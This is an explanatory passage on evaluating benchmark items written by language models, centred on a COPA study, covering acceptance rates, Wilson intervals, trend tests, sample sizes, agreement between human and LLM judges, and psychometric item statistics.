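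Results on the generated items did show that high COPA scores were not merely the product of memorization. The COPA test set is available online, so a model might have seen the answers during training, but it could not have memorized answers to items that did not yet exist. On the valid items written by each of the eleven models, the answering models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original test, with rank correlations of at least 0.89.

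### Limits of the design

The greatest weakness is that every acceptance rate depends on one person's judgments. Roemmele and Gordon report no ratings from a second COPA author and no repeat ratings by the same author. Their appendix covers only how similar the generated items are to the originals. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 393 rejected items another author would have accepted, or whether the same author would reject them again later.

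The paper also doesn't report whether the expert author knew which model had written each item. If so, this could have biased the comparison between models, since someone who expected good work from Llama 2 70B might have judged its borderline items more leniently. The expert author isn't named, but two of the three people who published COPA in 2011 also ran the 2024 study. It may well have been one of them, who would have known what the study set out to test. There is no sign that expectations affected the verdicts, but hiding the models' names would have been an easy precaution.

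The study also lacks a comparison with human writing. The researchers could have mixed original COPA items, or new ones by human writers, in with the generated items and asked the author to judge them all together. Without that comparison, Mistral 7B's 66% is hard to interpret, because its valid items would be only slightly behind human-written ones if the author rejected a quarter of those on a fresh reading, but far behind if the author accepted nearly all of them.

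Each task also used only one prompt design. Roemmele and Gordon chose wording that matched the definition of COPA rather than trying several versions and keeping the one that gave the best results. They acknowledge that different wording or more examples might have improved some models' results and changed how the models compared, so some of the differences may be specific to the prompts used. They also decline to explain why some model families did better than others, because the developers of most of the models had not fully documented their training.

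### Later work

There is no known replication of the study with models from 2025 or 2026, and no known published analysis reuses the released verdicts. Kamath and colleagues used COPA again in 2026, but only its original items. The closest later test of the main question is *BenchBench* (2026), which found a weaker rank correlation, about 0.37, between how well models answer and how well they design benchmarks.

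Because COPA is saturated, the accuracy ranking of current models would depend on a handful of items, which would complicate repeating the study. A COPA author could still judge the items these models write, but researchers would need a harder test to rank the models by accuracy.

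## Comparing acceptance rates between models

Acceptance rates in the COPA study ranged from 45% for Llama 2 7B to 66% for Mistral 7B. These rates are based on verdicts on only 58 Llama items and 92 Mistral items, so a few different verdicts would have changed both percentages noticeably. Any comparison between the models therefore has to take the counts into account.

### Recovering the counts

Roemmele and Gordon published acceptance rates but not the numbers of accepted items. Multiplying each rate by the number of valid items recovers these counts. For Mistral 7B, 0.663 × 92 ≈ 61. Only one whole number fits each model, because the published rates are precise to a tenth of a percentage point and one verdict changes a rate by at least 0.7 points. Chandrahas (2026) used the same method in *evalci* to recover how many of the 14,042 exam questions in the MMLU benchmark each of nine models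 had answered correctly.

The counts below, and the intervals and tests based on them, were calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the 2024 paper. The models are listed in order of answering accuracy.

| Model | Accepted / valid | Acceptance rate | 95% interval | Yield (of 300 outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 85/138 | 62% | 53–69% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 61/92 | 66% | 56–75% | 20% |
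| Phi-2 | 83/132 | 63% | 54–71% | 28% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53/98 | 54% | 44–64% | 18% |
| MPT-30B | 51/90 | 57% | 46–66% | 17% |
| Falcon-40B | 58/102 | 57% | 47–66% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26/58 | 45% | 33–58% | 9% |
| MPT-7B | 31/66 | 47% | 35–59% | 10% |
| BLOOM-176B | 34/68 | 50% | 38–62% | 11% |
| Falcon-7B | 17/34 | 50% | 34–66% | 6% |
| BLOOM-7B | 16/30 | 53% | 36–70% | 5% |
| All | 515/908 | 57% | | 16% |

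### How uncertain each rate is

The intervals in the table account for sampling error. If BLOOM-7B kept writing items indefinitely and the same author judged all the valid ones by the same standard, the share accepted would settle at some long-run rate. The 30 items in the study give only a rough estimate of that rate. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that captures the long-run rate in 95% of samples.

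These are Wilson intervals, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends for proportions. For an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n* items, the limits are:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. BLOOM-7B has *p* = 0.533 and *n* = 30, which gives:

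(0.533 + 0.064 ± 0.190) / 1.128 = 0.36 to 0.70

The more familiar formula for a confidence interval is *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this formula and the Wilson interval on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the familiar 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% even in small samples.

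The choice of formula makes little difference for the COPA rates because they are all fairly near 50%. For BLOOM-7B, the familiar formula gives 35% to 71%. However, it fails badly near 0% or 100%. If an author accepted all ten of a model's valid items, the familiar formula would give an interval of 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty despite the small sample, while the Wilson interval would be 72% to 100%.

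Two acceptance rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so treating any overlap as a sign of no real difference, as readers often do, is too strict. The intervals for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B overlap slightly, between 56% and 58%, yet a direct test of the difference between the two rates gives a *p*-value of about .0095. If the long-run rates were the same, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

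But these two models are the highest and lowest of eleven, and eleven models form 55 pairs. With that many comparisons, a gap that would be rare in any one of them is quite likely to appear in at least one. Chandrahas corrects for this with Holm's method, which begins by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons. Here the result is about .52, far above the usual .05 threshold, so the study does not establish a difference between any particular pair of models. Even with 14,042 questions per model, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU ranking could be due to chance.

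### A test of equality and a test for a trend

Pairwise comparisons are a poor way to find out whether the models differ at all. A single chi-squared test can do this by comparing the counts with those expected if every model had the same long-run rate. The best estimate of that common rate is 515/908, or 56.7%. At that rate, the author would have accepted about 32.9 of Llama 2 7B's 58 items and refused 25.1. The actual counts were 26 and 32. The test squares each difference between an observed count (*O*) and an expected count (*E*), divides by the expected count, and adds up the results over all models and both verdicts:

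χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E* = 15.0

Llama 2 7B contributes 3.3 of this total, and Mistral 7B contributes 3.4. With eleven models, the test has ten degrees of freedom, and χ² would have to exceed 18.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The *p*-value is .13, so the counts are compatible with all eleven models producing valid items at the same rate.

Compatible is a weak word, though, and small samples are compatible with a great deal. NIST's *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?* works through the same test for five lots of diodes. The defect rates ran only from 12% to 21%, but the test rejected equality. Each sample contained 300 diodes, whereas the COPA samples contain 83 items on average. (Rates near 50% also vary more by chance than rates near 15%.)

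The equality test also ignores how well each model answers COPA. It would give the same 15.0 if the eleven acceptance rates belonged to the models in any other order. Roemmele and Gordon were interested in one pattern in particular, a rise in quality with answering accuracy, and the Cochran–Armitage test looks only for that. With *a* for a model's accepted items, *n* for its valid items, *x* for its answering accuracy, *x̄* for the average accuracy weighted by *n*, and *p̄* for the overall acceptance rate:

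*z* = Σ*a*(*x* − *x̄*) / √( *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) Σ*n*(*x* − *x̄*)² ) = 5.75 / √(0.245 × 16.7) = 2.8

If there were no trend, a value at least this far from zero would occur about once in 200 samples (*p* = .005). The corresponding straight line rises from an acceptance rate of 47% at BLOOM-7B's answering accuracy to 62% at Llama 2 70B's, a gain of about 15 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 26).

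The same 908 verdicts show a trend but no significant difference between the models because the equality test combines a fairly clear trend with noise. Its χ² of 15.0 divides into 8.0 for the trend, with one degree of freedom, and 7.0 for everything else, with nine. Chance alone would rarely produce a value as large as 8.0 with one degree of freedom, but with nine it would produce slightly more than 7.0 on average. The trend test is therefore better for a question about answering accuracy, provided that the researcher had that question in mind before looking at the rates, as Roemmele and Gordon did.

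The trend and the reported rank correlation of 0.76 come from the same verdicts, so the trend is not separate evidence. It does show that the association holds when models with few valid items are given less weight, and it gives the size of the rise, which a rank correlation does not.

However, the trend depends heavily on the three best answerers. The author accepted 229 of the 362 valid items by Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2 (63%), but only 286 of the 546 by the other eight models (52%). Among those eight, the trend test gives *z* = 0.9, well within the range of chance, although their answering accuracy ranges from 53% to 85%. This split was made after the fact and doesn't test a prior hypothesis, but it suggests caution about treating the trend as a straight line. The data fit a steady rise no better than a pattern in which quality hardly changes until a model answers COPA very well.

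### Acceptance rate or yield

BLOOM-7B answers COPA barely better than chance, yet its acceptance rate is not far below that of Llama 2 70B. This is because the rate covers only items that human raters judged valid, and they rejected 270 of BLOOM-7B's 300 items. A weak model that imitates COPA's style will occasionally produce a sensible premise with two sensible alternatives, and these items may not be very different from a stronger model's valid items. The raters rejected only a little over half of Llama 2 70B's items, so its acceptance rate reflects much less filtering than BLOOM-7B's.

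The yield adds the rejected outputs back to the denominator, which widens the gap between the two models to 5% against 28%. Yields differ across the eleven models by far more than chance would explain, with a χ² of about 148, compared with 15.0 for acceptance rates. The ranking of models by yield is also closer to their ranking by answering accuracy than the ranking by acceptance rate is, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

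The reconstructed yields are approximate because Roemmele and Gordon drew the 300 outputs after the format test, replaced up to five potentially offensive items per model, and omitted one valid item from six of the sets. Together, these steps could change a yield by at most about one percentage point.

The yield is more useful to someone building a benchmark with a model's help, because it determines how much material people have to read. To get 500 accepted items, the size of COPA's test half, they would need about 1,800 outputs from Llama 2 70B or about 9,400 from BLOOM-7B. The acceptance rate matters more to someone who already has an easy way to find valid items, or who wants to know whether a model has learned the authoring standards that go beyond a correct key.

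Yield alone doesn't show where a model goes wrong. A model that writes many valid but trivial items could have the same yield as one that writes few valid items, nearly all of them good. The first would need to get better at writing items that suit COPA's purpose, and the second at reasoning reliably about causes. A study should therefore report the number of outputs, valid items and accepted items for each model.

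The denominator also matters when comparing studies. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five recent models write exam questions about severe short-sightedness. Experts rated 91.7% of ChatGPT-5.4's questions and 90.0% of Gemini 3's as directly usable. They rated every question the models produced, including any with a wrong key, so the most comparable COPA figure for Llama 2 70B is its yield of 28%, not its acceptance rate of 62%. Even that comparison is loose, because the subject, instructions and standard of acceptance all differed.

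### What a fair comparison needs

Models should write items under the same conditions. Roemmele and Gordon gave all eleven models the same prompt design and the same settings for random sampling, which control how often a model picks a less likely word. More cautious settings would probably produce more valid items but also more repetitive ones, so using different settings for different models would bias the comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave each model the same 60 tasks in the same Chinese prompt, with a new conversation for every task. They could not equalize the sampling settings because the public websites do not let users control them.

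Identical conditions can still favor one model, because a prompt that suits Llama may not suit BLOOM. Researchers can instead adjust the prompt for each model, using the same number of attempts for each and leaving the outputs they used for tuning out of the comparison. This measures how each model performs with a prompt tuned to it, rather than how it performs without tuning, as a common prompt does. Either method is fair if every model gets the same treatment.

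Raters should not know which model wrote each item, and they should see the items in random order. Even if the names are hidden, a rater who reads all of one model's items together may become stricter as the day goes on, or may find an ordinary item impressive after twenty poor ones, and the change will look like a difference between models. Roemmele and Gordon do not report the order in which the author read the items. Jiang and colleagues removed the models' names and shuffled all 300 questions before two ophthalmologists rated them.

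Human-written items belong in the same shuffled pile, as a reference for the models' rates. For COPA the human items would have to be new, since an author would recognize many of the originals and could hardly refuse them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Multiple-Choice Questions for Ophthalmology Education* shows the benefit. Ten ophthalmologists rated questions by GPT-4 and by human experts on the same scales, and the combined median was 9 for both. A 9 for GPT-4 alone might have reflected generous graders. (Equal medians do not rule out a difference in how many questions were bad enough to refuse, for which a count of accepted items is more informative.)

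Few studies include human-written questions for comparison. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of model-written questions for health education and found that only five did. Only two compared different models. The study by Jiang and colleagues, though otherwise careful, had no human-written questions either.

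Each group of near-duplicates should count as one item. If a model writes three versions of an item about someone who forgot an umbrella and got wet, the author will probably give all three the same verdict, and a benchmark can use only one of them. Ninety valid items made up of three versions each of thirty ideas provide little more information than thirty items, so the usual interval would be much too narrow. The yield should exclude the extra versions from the accepted count but include them in the total outputs, because producing and reading them took effort. Roemmele and Gordon do not report checking whether generated items resembled each other.

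### How many items are enough

Researchers can estimate the necessary number of items before they begin. Suppose that one model has a long-run acceptance rate of 55% and another has 65%, and that a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations for medical researchers, gives this formula for the number of items needed from each model, where *p̄* is the average of the two rates:

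*n* = [ 1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.55 and 0.65:

*n* = (1.358 + 0.580)² / 0.01 ≈ 376

As a check, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, lists a sample size of 389 per group to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 60%, and 358 per group to distinguish 60% from 70%.

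To yield 376 valid items at the validity rates in the COPA study, Llama 2 70B would have to produce about 810 outputs and BLOOM-7B about 3,760. None of the eleven models had more than 139 valid items. With 100 valid items from each of two models, the chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 55% and 65% is only about 30%, so it is unsurprising that the study could not distinguish individual pairs of models. Testing all 55 pairs, with a correction for the number of comparisons, would require roughly 830 valid items per model.

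Jiang and colleagues chose 60 questions per model for practical reasons and wrote that this kind of study lacks established methods for choosing a sample size. The sample-size formula for comparing two proportions would have been a reasonable start. The acceptance rates were 91.7% for ChatGPT-5.4 (55 of 60) and 90.0% for Gemini 3 (54 of 60), a difference of one question. The Wilson intervals are 82% to 96% and 80% to 95%.

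A study can compare models more precisely with the same number of items if the models all write for the same prompts and the analysis compares them prompt by prompt. Good items are easier to write for some prompts than for others, and comparing models on the same prompt largely cancels out this variation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this pairing for models that answer the same questions, and Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for it. Pairing is easy to apply to the yield, because each model either does or does not produce an accepted item for each prompt. It is much less useful for the acceptance rate, because a prompt drops out of the comparison if either model fails to write a valid item for it.

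## Evidence from repeated ratings: how far judges of quality agree

The confidence intervals for COPA acceptance rates account for chance in which items each model wrote, but not for uncertainty in the author's verdicts. If another expert would have accepted different items, the intervals are too narrow. Roemmele and Gordon did not collect a second set of verdicts, so evidence about how far experts agree has to come from other benchmarks and related kinds of rating.

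### Would a second expert accept the same items?

The closest test comes from *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems in wireless communication. Experts scored candidate questions from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more was a vote to include the question. At least two experts scored each of 2,454 candidates. Pairs of experts agreed on whether to include a question 64.1% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.16. Their scores were within one point in 79.6% of pairs, but a 2 and a 3 are one point apart and lead to opposite decisions.

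Agreement of 64% sounds respectable, but the published figures imply that experts who accepted questions just as often, without reading them, would have agreed about 57% of the time. A short calculation shows what so low a kappa means for the choice of items. If two raters each accept a share *p* of the items, then

share of the first rater's accepted items that the second also accepts = *p* + κ(1 − *p*)

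share of the first rater's refused items that the second accepts = *p*(1 − κ)

If both experts in a pair accepted questions equally often, the wireless figures fit an acceptance rate *p* of about 0.69. The second expert would then accept 74% of the questions the first had accepted and 58% of those the first had rejected.

One COPA author accepted 515 of 908 valid items. If a second author also accepted 515, but the two agreed only as well as the wireless experts did, they would have about 329 accepted items in common, and the first author would have rejected the second's other 186. With a kappa of 0.8, they would have about 470 in common. Agreement between the COPA authors may well be nearer the higher figure, since their items are short and they developed the format together, but nobody has tested this.

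### How 97% agreement can be weak

Two people audited a sample of the model-written questions in *BenchBench*, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's mental states. They marked whether each question had a fatal flaw, and both completed their ratings for 146 questions. They agreed on 97.3% of these, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32.

The published figures fit only one pattern. Agreement of 97.3% means that the raters differed on four questions, and at least one of them flagged five questions in all, so they must have flagged one question together. Alpha compares how often two ratings of the same question differ with how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ:

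α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The observed disagreement is 4/146, or 0.027. The pool has 292 ratings, of which six are flags and 286 are not, so two random ratings would differ with a probability of 2 × 6 × 286 / (292 × 291), or 0.040. This gives:

α = 1 − 0.0274 / 0.0404 = 0.32

Nearly all the agreement comes from the 141 questions that neither rater flagged. The raters agreed much less on which questions were bad. If one rater had passed every question without reading it and the other had flagged three, they would have agreed on 97.9% of the questions, slightly more than the real raters did.

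The alpha of 0.32 is also very imprecise. If both raters had flagged two of the five questions, alpha would have been 0.56, and if both had flagged none, it would have been about −0.01. The audit is therefore too weak to establish how well people recognize fatal flaws. It is even weaker evidence for comparing the six models that wrote the questions, since no model had more than two questions flagged.

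The same raters scored each question from 1 to 5 on four scales. Alpha was 0.02 for the correctness of the key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for solvability and −0.88 for ambiguity. A negative alpha means that two ratings of the same question differed more than two random ratings would. This happens, for example, when one rater gives almost every question a 5 and the other a 4. They rarely agree, although two ratings drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time. *BenchBench* attributes the low values to differences in how the raters used the scales and to scores bunched near the top, and doesn't rely on them. For ambiguity, the raters may also have read the scale in opposite directions, with one giving a 5 to very ambiguous questions and the other to perfectly clear ones.

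Low alpha can also reflect the material more than the raters. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes experienced assessors who had long worked together and who rated the same six counseling sessions. Their scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.24, partly because the sessions were so similar in quality. A set of items that are nearly all good also leaves little variation for raters to agree about, so a fair test of agreement needs many items that should be rejected.

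### Agreement on written rules

Raters might agree more if they had explicit rules to apply. Balepur and colleagues tested this with BenchMarker, the tool they used to check 12 benchmarks. It has a language model check each item against 19 rules, one at a time, and give a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation for each.

To validate the tool, Balepur and colleagues compared the outputs of 23 language models with human labels, each of which records whether one item breaks one rule. They used 3,419 labels on items from research benchmarks and 4,123 existing labels on university exam questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a kappa of 0.53 on the research benchmarks but only 0.33 on the exams. SAQUET, whose developers had tuned it on those exams, reached 0.48 on them.

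Raw accuracy would have suggested the opposite, because Gemini matched 86% of the labels on the exams and only 82% on the research benchmarks. But breaches were much rarer in the exams, so a program that always answered "no flaw" would have matched 93% of the labels there, with a kappa of zero.

The human labels are uncertain too. One researcher labeled all the benchmark items for writing flaws, and a second labeled 50 items for each rule. They agreed on at least 85% of items for every rule, but Balepur and colleagues report no kappa. If both researchers had flagged 26% of items, the overall rate of violations in these labels, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.61. If both had flagged only 8% of items for a rule, 85% agreement would be no better than chance.

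Even these two researchers disagreed on up to 15% of items for a given rule, so some of the 25% disagreement between crowdworkers and experts may also occur between experts.

### Language models as judges of quality

A model can also learn from past decisions without a list of rules. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, trained a classifier on the records of a large American school-testing program. The program had permanently rejected 34% of 52,759 English and mathematics items, for reasons including poor content, unfairness and bad results in trials with students. The classifier used each item's text and a short critique by a small language model to predict whether the program had kept the item.

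The classifier correctly predicted the verdict on 75% of new items, compared with 66% for always predicting acceptance. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.45, which is fairly good considering that the classifier saw no reading passages, pictures or answer keys, and that some rejections had nothing to do with an item's text. But it detected only 27% of the items that reviewers had rejected over bias, fairness or accessibility. A record of verdicts evidently conveys part of an institution's standards, and some parts much better than others. Reasons for the rejections would help, but only 19% of the rejected items in the test set had a usable one.

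Models without such training often accept far more or far fewer items than experts do. In *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design*, Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2026) had eight small models judge data science questions that larger models had written. One criterion was whether the judge would use the question, a decision close to the one the COPA author had to make. Across five prompt designs, experts rated 75% to 96% of GPT-4's questions as high-quality. Phi-4 mini accepted at most 2% of them, Gemma 3 accepted 15% to 24%, and Mistral Small accepted 98% to 100%.

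For one prompt design, Mistral Small accepted all of GPT-4's questions and the experts accepted 96%, so the two agreed on 96%. Mistral Small scores very well on some measures, such as this one, but the result doesn't show that it can recognize a bad question, because it rejected none.

Stronger models also differ in how leniently they rate questions. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had four of them rate the same 200 questions about microscopy. The average overall quality score was 3.84 out of 5 from GPT-5.5, 4.05 from Claude Opus 4.7, 4.18 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.74 from Qwen 3.6 Max. The paper presents these scores as strong evidence that the questions are close to expert quality. This claims too much, because no human expert rated the same questions, so it is unknown which model's scores were closest to an expert's. The averages also don't show whether the four models gave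 low scores to the same questions.

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of the danger of relying on one judge. It describes a system that writes English questions for American schools. A commercial evaluator, itself a language model, passed 97.8% of 9,074 questions. But the system had learned from the same evaluator's ratings throughout its development, so it may have learned to write questions that this particular evaluator tends to pass.

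Chen and colleagues then gave a sample to three other models, which did not know the evaluator's verdicts. These are the shares they accepted of 100 questions of each type:

| Judge | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 99% |

The judges nearly agree about the multiple-choice questions as a group but differ widely on the other questions. The answer key for a fill-in-the-blank question has to list every acceptable answer, and the most common objection from Gemini and GPT-5.1 was that something was missing. These two stricter judges found a weakness that the original pass rate had largely hidden.

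Agreement on individual questions was poor. Kappa between the original evaluator and each of the others was 0.33 to 0.43 in a sample with extra failures, and fell to about 0.13 when Chen and colleagues adjusted for how rare failures were in ordinary production. The three new judges agreed with each other no better, although they had the same written definition of an unacceptable question, so giving judges the same instructions is evidently not enough to make them apply the same standard.

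### Three causes of disagreement

Two judges may disagree because one or both are inconsistent, because one is stricter, or because they value different things. Agreement statistics alone don't show which is the case. In these invented examples, two authors each judge 100 items and disagree on 20:

| Cause | Accepted by A | Accepted by B | Disagreements | If both rate the items again | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
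| Random error | 60 | 60 | 10 in each direction, with no pattern | Many verdicts change | 0.58 |
| Different severity | 60 | 40 | A accepts all 20 and B refuses them | The same 20 remain in dispute | 0.62 |
| Different standards | 60 | 60 | A refuses 10 trivial items, B refuses 10 that need unstated assumptions | The same 20 remain in dispute | 0.58 |

When judges contradict themselves, their ratings contain random error. In the wireless records, the same expert scored the same question more than once in 168 cases, and the scores conflicted in 74 of them. Some of those conflicts may be only one point, and an expert may have seen a revised version of the question, but such frequent changes suggest that inconsistency contributed to the low kappa. The evaluator that Chen and colleagues used was much more consistent, changing its verdict on only 6.6% of fill-in-the-blank questions when it rated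 them again. That is far too few to explain why Gemini refused 33% of such questions and the evaluator refused only 4%.

The remedy for random error is more ratings. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In another part of the German study, four school-counseling experts rated how helpful 24 sessions were. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.53, and the formula gives 4 × 0.53 / (1 + 3 × 0.53) = 0.82 for the average of all four, which matches the reported figure. A majority vote among three authors would similarly make judgments of benchmark items more reliable. Random error also affects a model's acceptance rate less than it affects the judgment of any single item, because mistaken acceptances and rejections partly cancel out over many items.

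**Differences in severity** don't disappear when the same judges give more ratings, because a strict judge will be strict again. They do little harm if every judge rates items from every model, since a strict judge then lowers every model's rate. One COPA author judged all eleven models' items, so severity alone can't explain the differences between models unless it changed during the judging. If one author had judged Llama's items and another BLOOM's, a difference in severity would have looked like a difference in the models' writing.

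When several judges share the work, researchers can have them practice on the same examples, or subtract each judge's average score before comparing items. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) separates severity, or how harshly each judge scores, from other disagreement in this way for two language models that graded answers to research questions. The models agreed most on whether an answer combined findings from at least two papers, which they could check by counting. Their scores on this criterion had a rank correlation of 0.81 and nearly equal averages. They agreed least on the criterion that called for the most general impression, where correcting for severity alone could not have removed the disagreement.

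When authors apply different standards, they should discuss them, because averaging their verdicts would hide the disagreement. If one author refuses trivial items and another accepts them, the average verdict on a trivial item is a half-acceptance that matches neither view. The authors should decide whether triviality is a reason for refusal and write the decision down, or report their acceptance rates separately. Similarly, whether a missing synonym in the key should disqualify a fill-in-the-blank question depends on how the school will mark the answers, so adding more judges can't settle it.

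### One insider or a shared standard

Roemmele and Gordon treat one COPA author as a sufficient judge. The argument for this is that the acceptance test is whether an author would add the item to COPA, which only an author can answer. Experts who disagree would be applying a different standard, so ratings that included their votes would no longer measure how well the items suit COPA as designed. Maeda and Lu cite a related argument by Pelánek and colleagues, who doubt that sorting items into good and bad is a well-defined task, because the answer depends on context and is partly subjective. If so, it makes sense to choose a judge from the relevant context, which here is a COPA author.

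The argument against relying on one author's judgment is that a measurement should give much the same result whoever makes it, and nobody can check this if only one person can apply the standard. COPA also had three authors, and if they would accept substantially different items, there is no single COPA standard for the chosen author to represent.

There is some evidence that outsiders can learn an insider's standard once it is written down. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts rated information sources using editorial standards they had not helped write. On about 150 new sources, alpha was 0.83 for classifying the type of source and 0.69 for the other standard, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.67. Judging a source is a different task from judging a test item, and two experts can agree with each other without agreeing with the people who wrote the standards.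 Still, both values are far higher than the wireless experts' 0.16, so agreement is not always low when experts judge quality.

The argument for using an insider's standard is convincing, but repeated ratings are still needed because an insider can be inconsistent. If one author's verdicts are consistent, they can support the claim that this author would accept more of one model's items than another's. The broader claim that one model writes better COPA items also requires similar verdicts from other people who understand the benchmark.

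Researchers could test this with the items that Roemmele and Gordon released. The original author, a second COPA author and a newcomer who had studied the other items and their verdicts could each judge the same 200 valid items, in random order and without seeing the models' names. If kappa were about 0.6, 200 items would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.11. If the original author often changed verdicts, that would suggest random error. If both authors were consistent but disagreed with each other, the acceptance rates would reflect one person's standard rather than COPA's. If the newcomer agreed with the authors about as well as they agreed with each other, future studies would not need a COPA author as the judge.

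## Evidence from test-takers: how item quality affects answers

When experts disagree about an item's quality, the answers people or models give to it provide further evidence. Test developers mainly use two statistics to analyze these answers. Difficulty is measured by the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly, and discrimination by how much more often high scorers answer it correctly than low scorers.

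### Difficulty and discrimination

The usual measure of difficulty is the share of test-takers who choose the key:

*p* = number who answer correctly / number who answer

A high *p* therefore means an easy item. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), a study of model-written questions in Portuguese, reports 1 − *p* so that higher values mean harder items.

The simplest measure of discrimination compares test-takers who did well overall with those who did badly:

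*D* = *p* among high scorers − *p* among low scorers

Another measure uses every test-taker's score. It correlates success on the item (*x*, which is 1 or 0) with the score on the rest of the test (*s*):

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √( Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² )

In this invented example, six models answer four items from a longer benchmark:

| Model | Score on the rest | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
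|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ***p*** | | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ***D*** (top three − bottom three) | | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| ***r*** | | 0.83 | undefined | 0 | −0.62 |

For item 1, *r* = 40 / √(1.33 × 1,750) = 0.83, so the item separates strong models from weak ones well. Item 2 doesn't separate them at all, because every model gets it right. Items 3 and 4 are equally difficult, but success on item 3 is unrelated to ability, which might happen if the wording is vague. The models that get item 4 right are mostly weak. A wrong answer key often produces this pattern, because models that give the correct answer are marked wrong.

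*Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026), which describes how researchers repaired a faulty physics question, gives typical targets of 0.3 to 0.9 for *p* and at least 0.2 for discrimination. It also notes that very easy and very hard items tend to discriminate less.

An item that an expert approves can still measure poorly, because both statistics depend on who takes the test. COPA's items would presumably still pass expert review, but the benchmark is saturated, so most of them can no longer separate strong models from one another. Conversely, a flawed item may discriminate well for the wrong reason, for example if good students are quicker to notice that the longest option is usually correct.

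### Questions that look good to lecturers

*Looks good on paper* reports two studies of PREPARE, a system that uses language models to write multiple-choice questions. In the first, 109 university lecturers chose questions for a mock exam, and 45% of their choices were model-written. Their opinions of the model-written and human-written questions were broadly similar. In the second, 336 first-year students took tests containing both kinds, and the model-written questions performed worse overall on psychometric measures.

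One likely reason is that lecturers find it hard to judge distractors. They can see that an option is wrong but may not be able to tell whether it would tempt a beginner. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found weak distractors in dentistry questions written by Claude. It compared 30 of these questions, all unedited, with 30 by teaching staff. The median share of correct answers was 84% for Claude's questions and 72% for the staff's. The staff's questions also had higher discrimination, by 0.16 on average (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27). In five of Claude's questions, none of the three distractors worked, while every staff question had at least one that did.

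These studies compare the average quality of two sources of questions, so they do not establish that the questions experts like best discriminate worst. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) comes closer, because students both answered and rated the questions in a test written by GPT-4o mini. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on the questions and −0.24 with discrimination, so they tended to prefer easy questions and to give slightly lower ratings to questions that separated students well. Experts rated the questions much higher, at about 4.5 out of 5, but their ratings followed similar trends. The negative correlation is weak, so it mainly shows that ratings were a poor guide to discrimination.

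Expert opinion and student results sometimes agree. The IEA, which runs the international school assessment TIMSS, mixed model-written items with original ones (IEA, 2025). Subject experts considered the model-written items less suitable overall, and those items also performed worse when students answered them.

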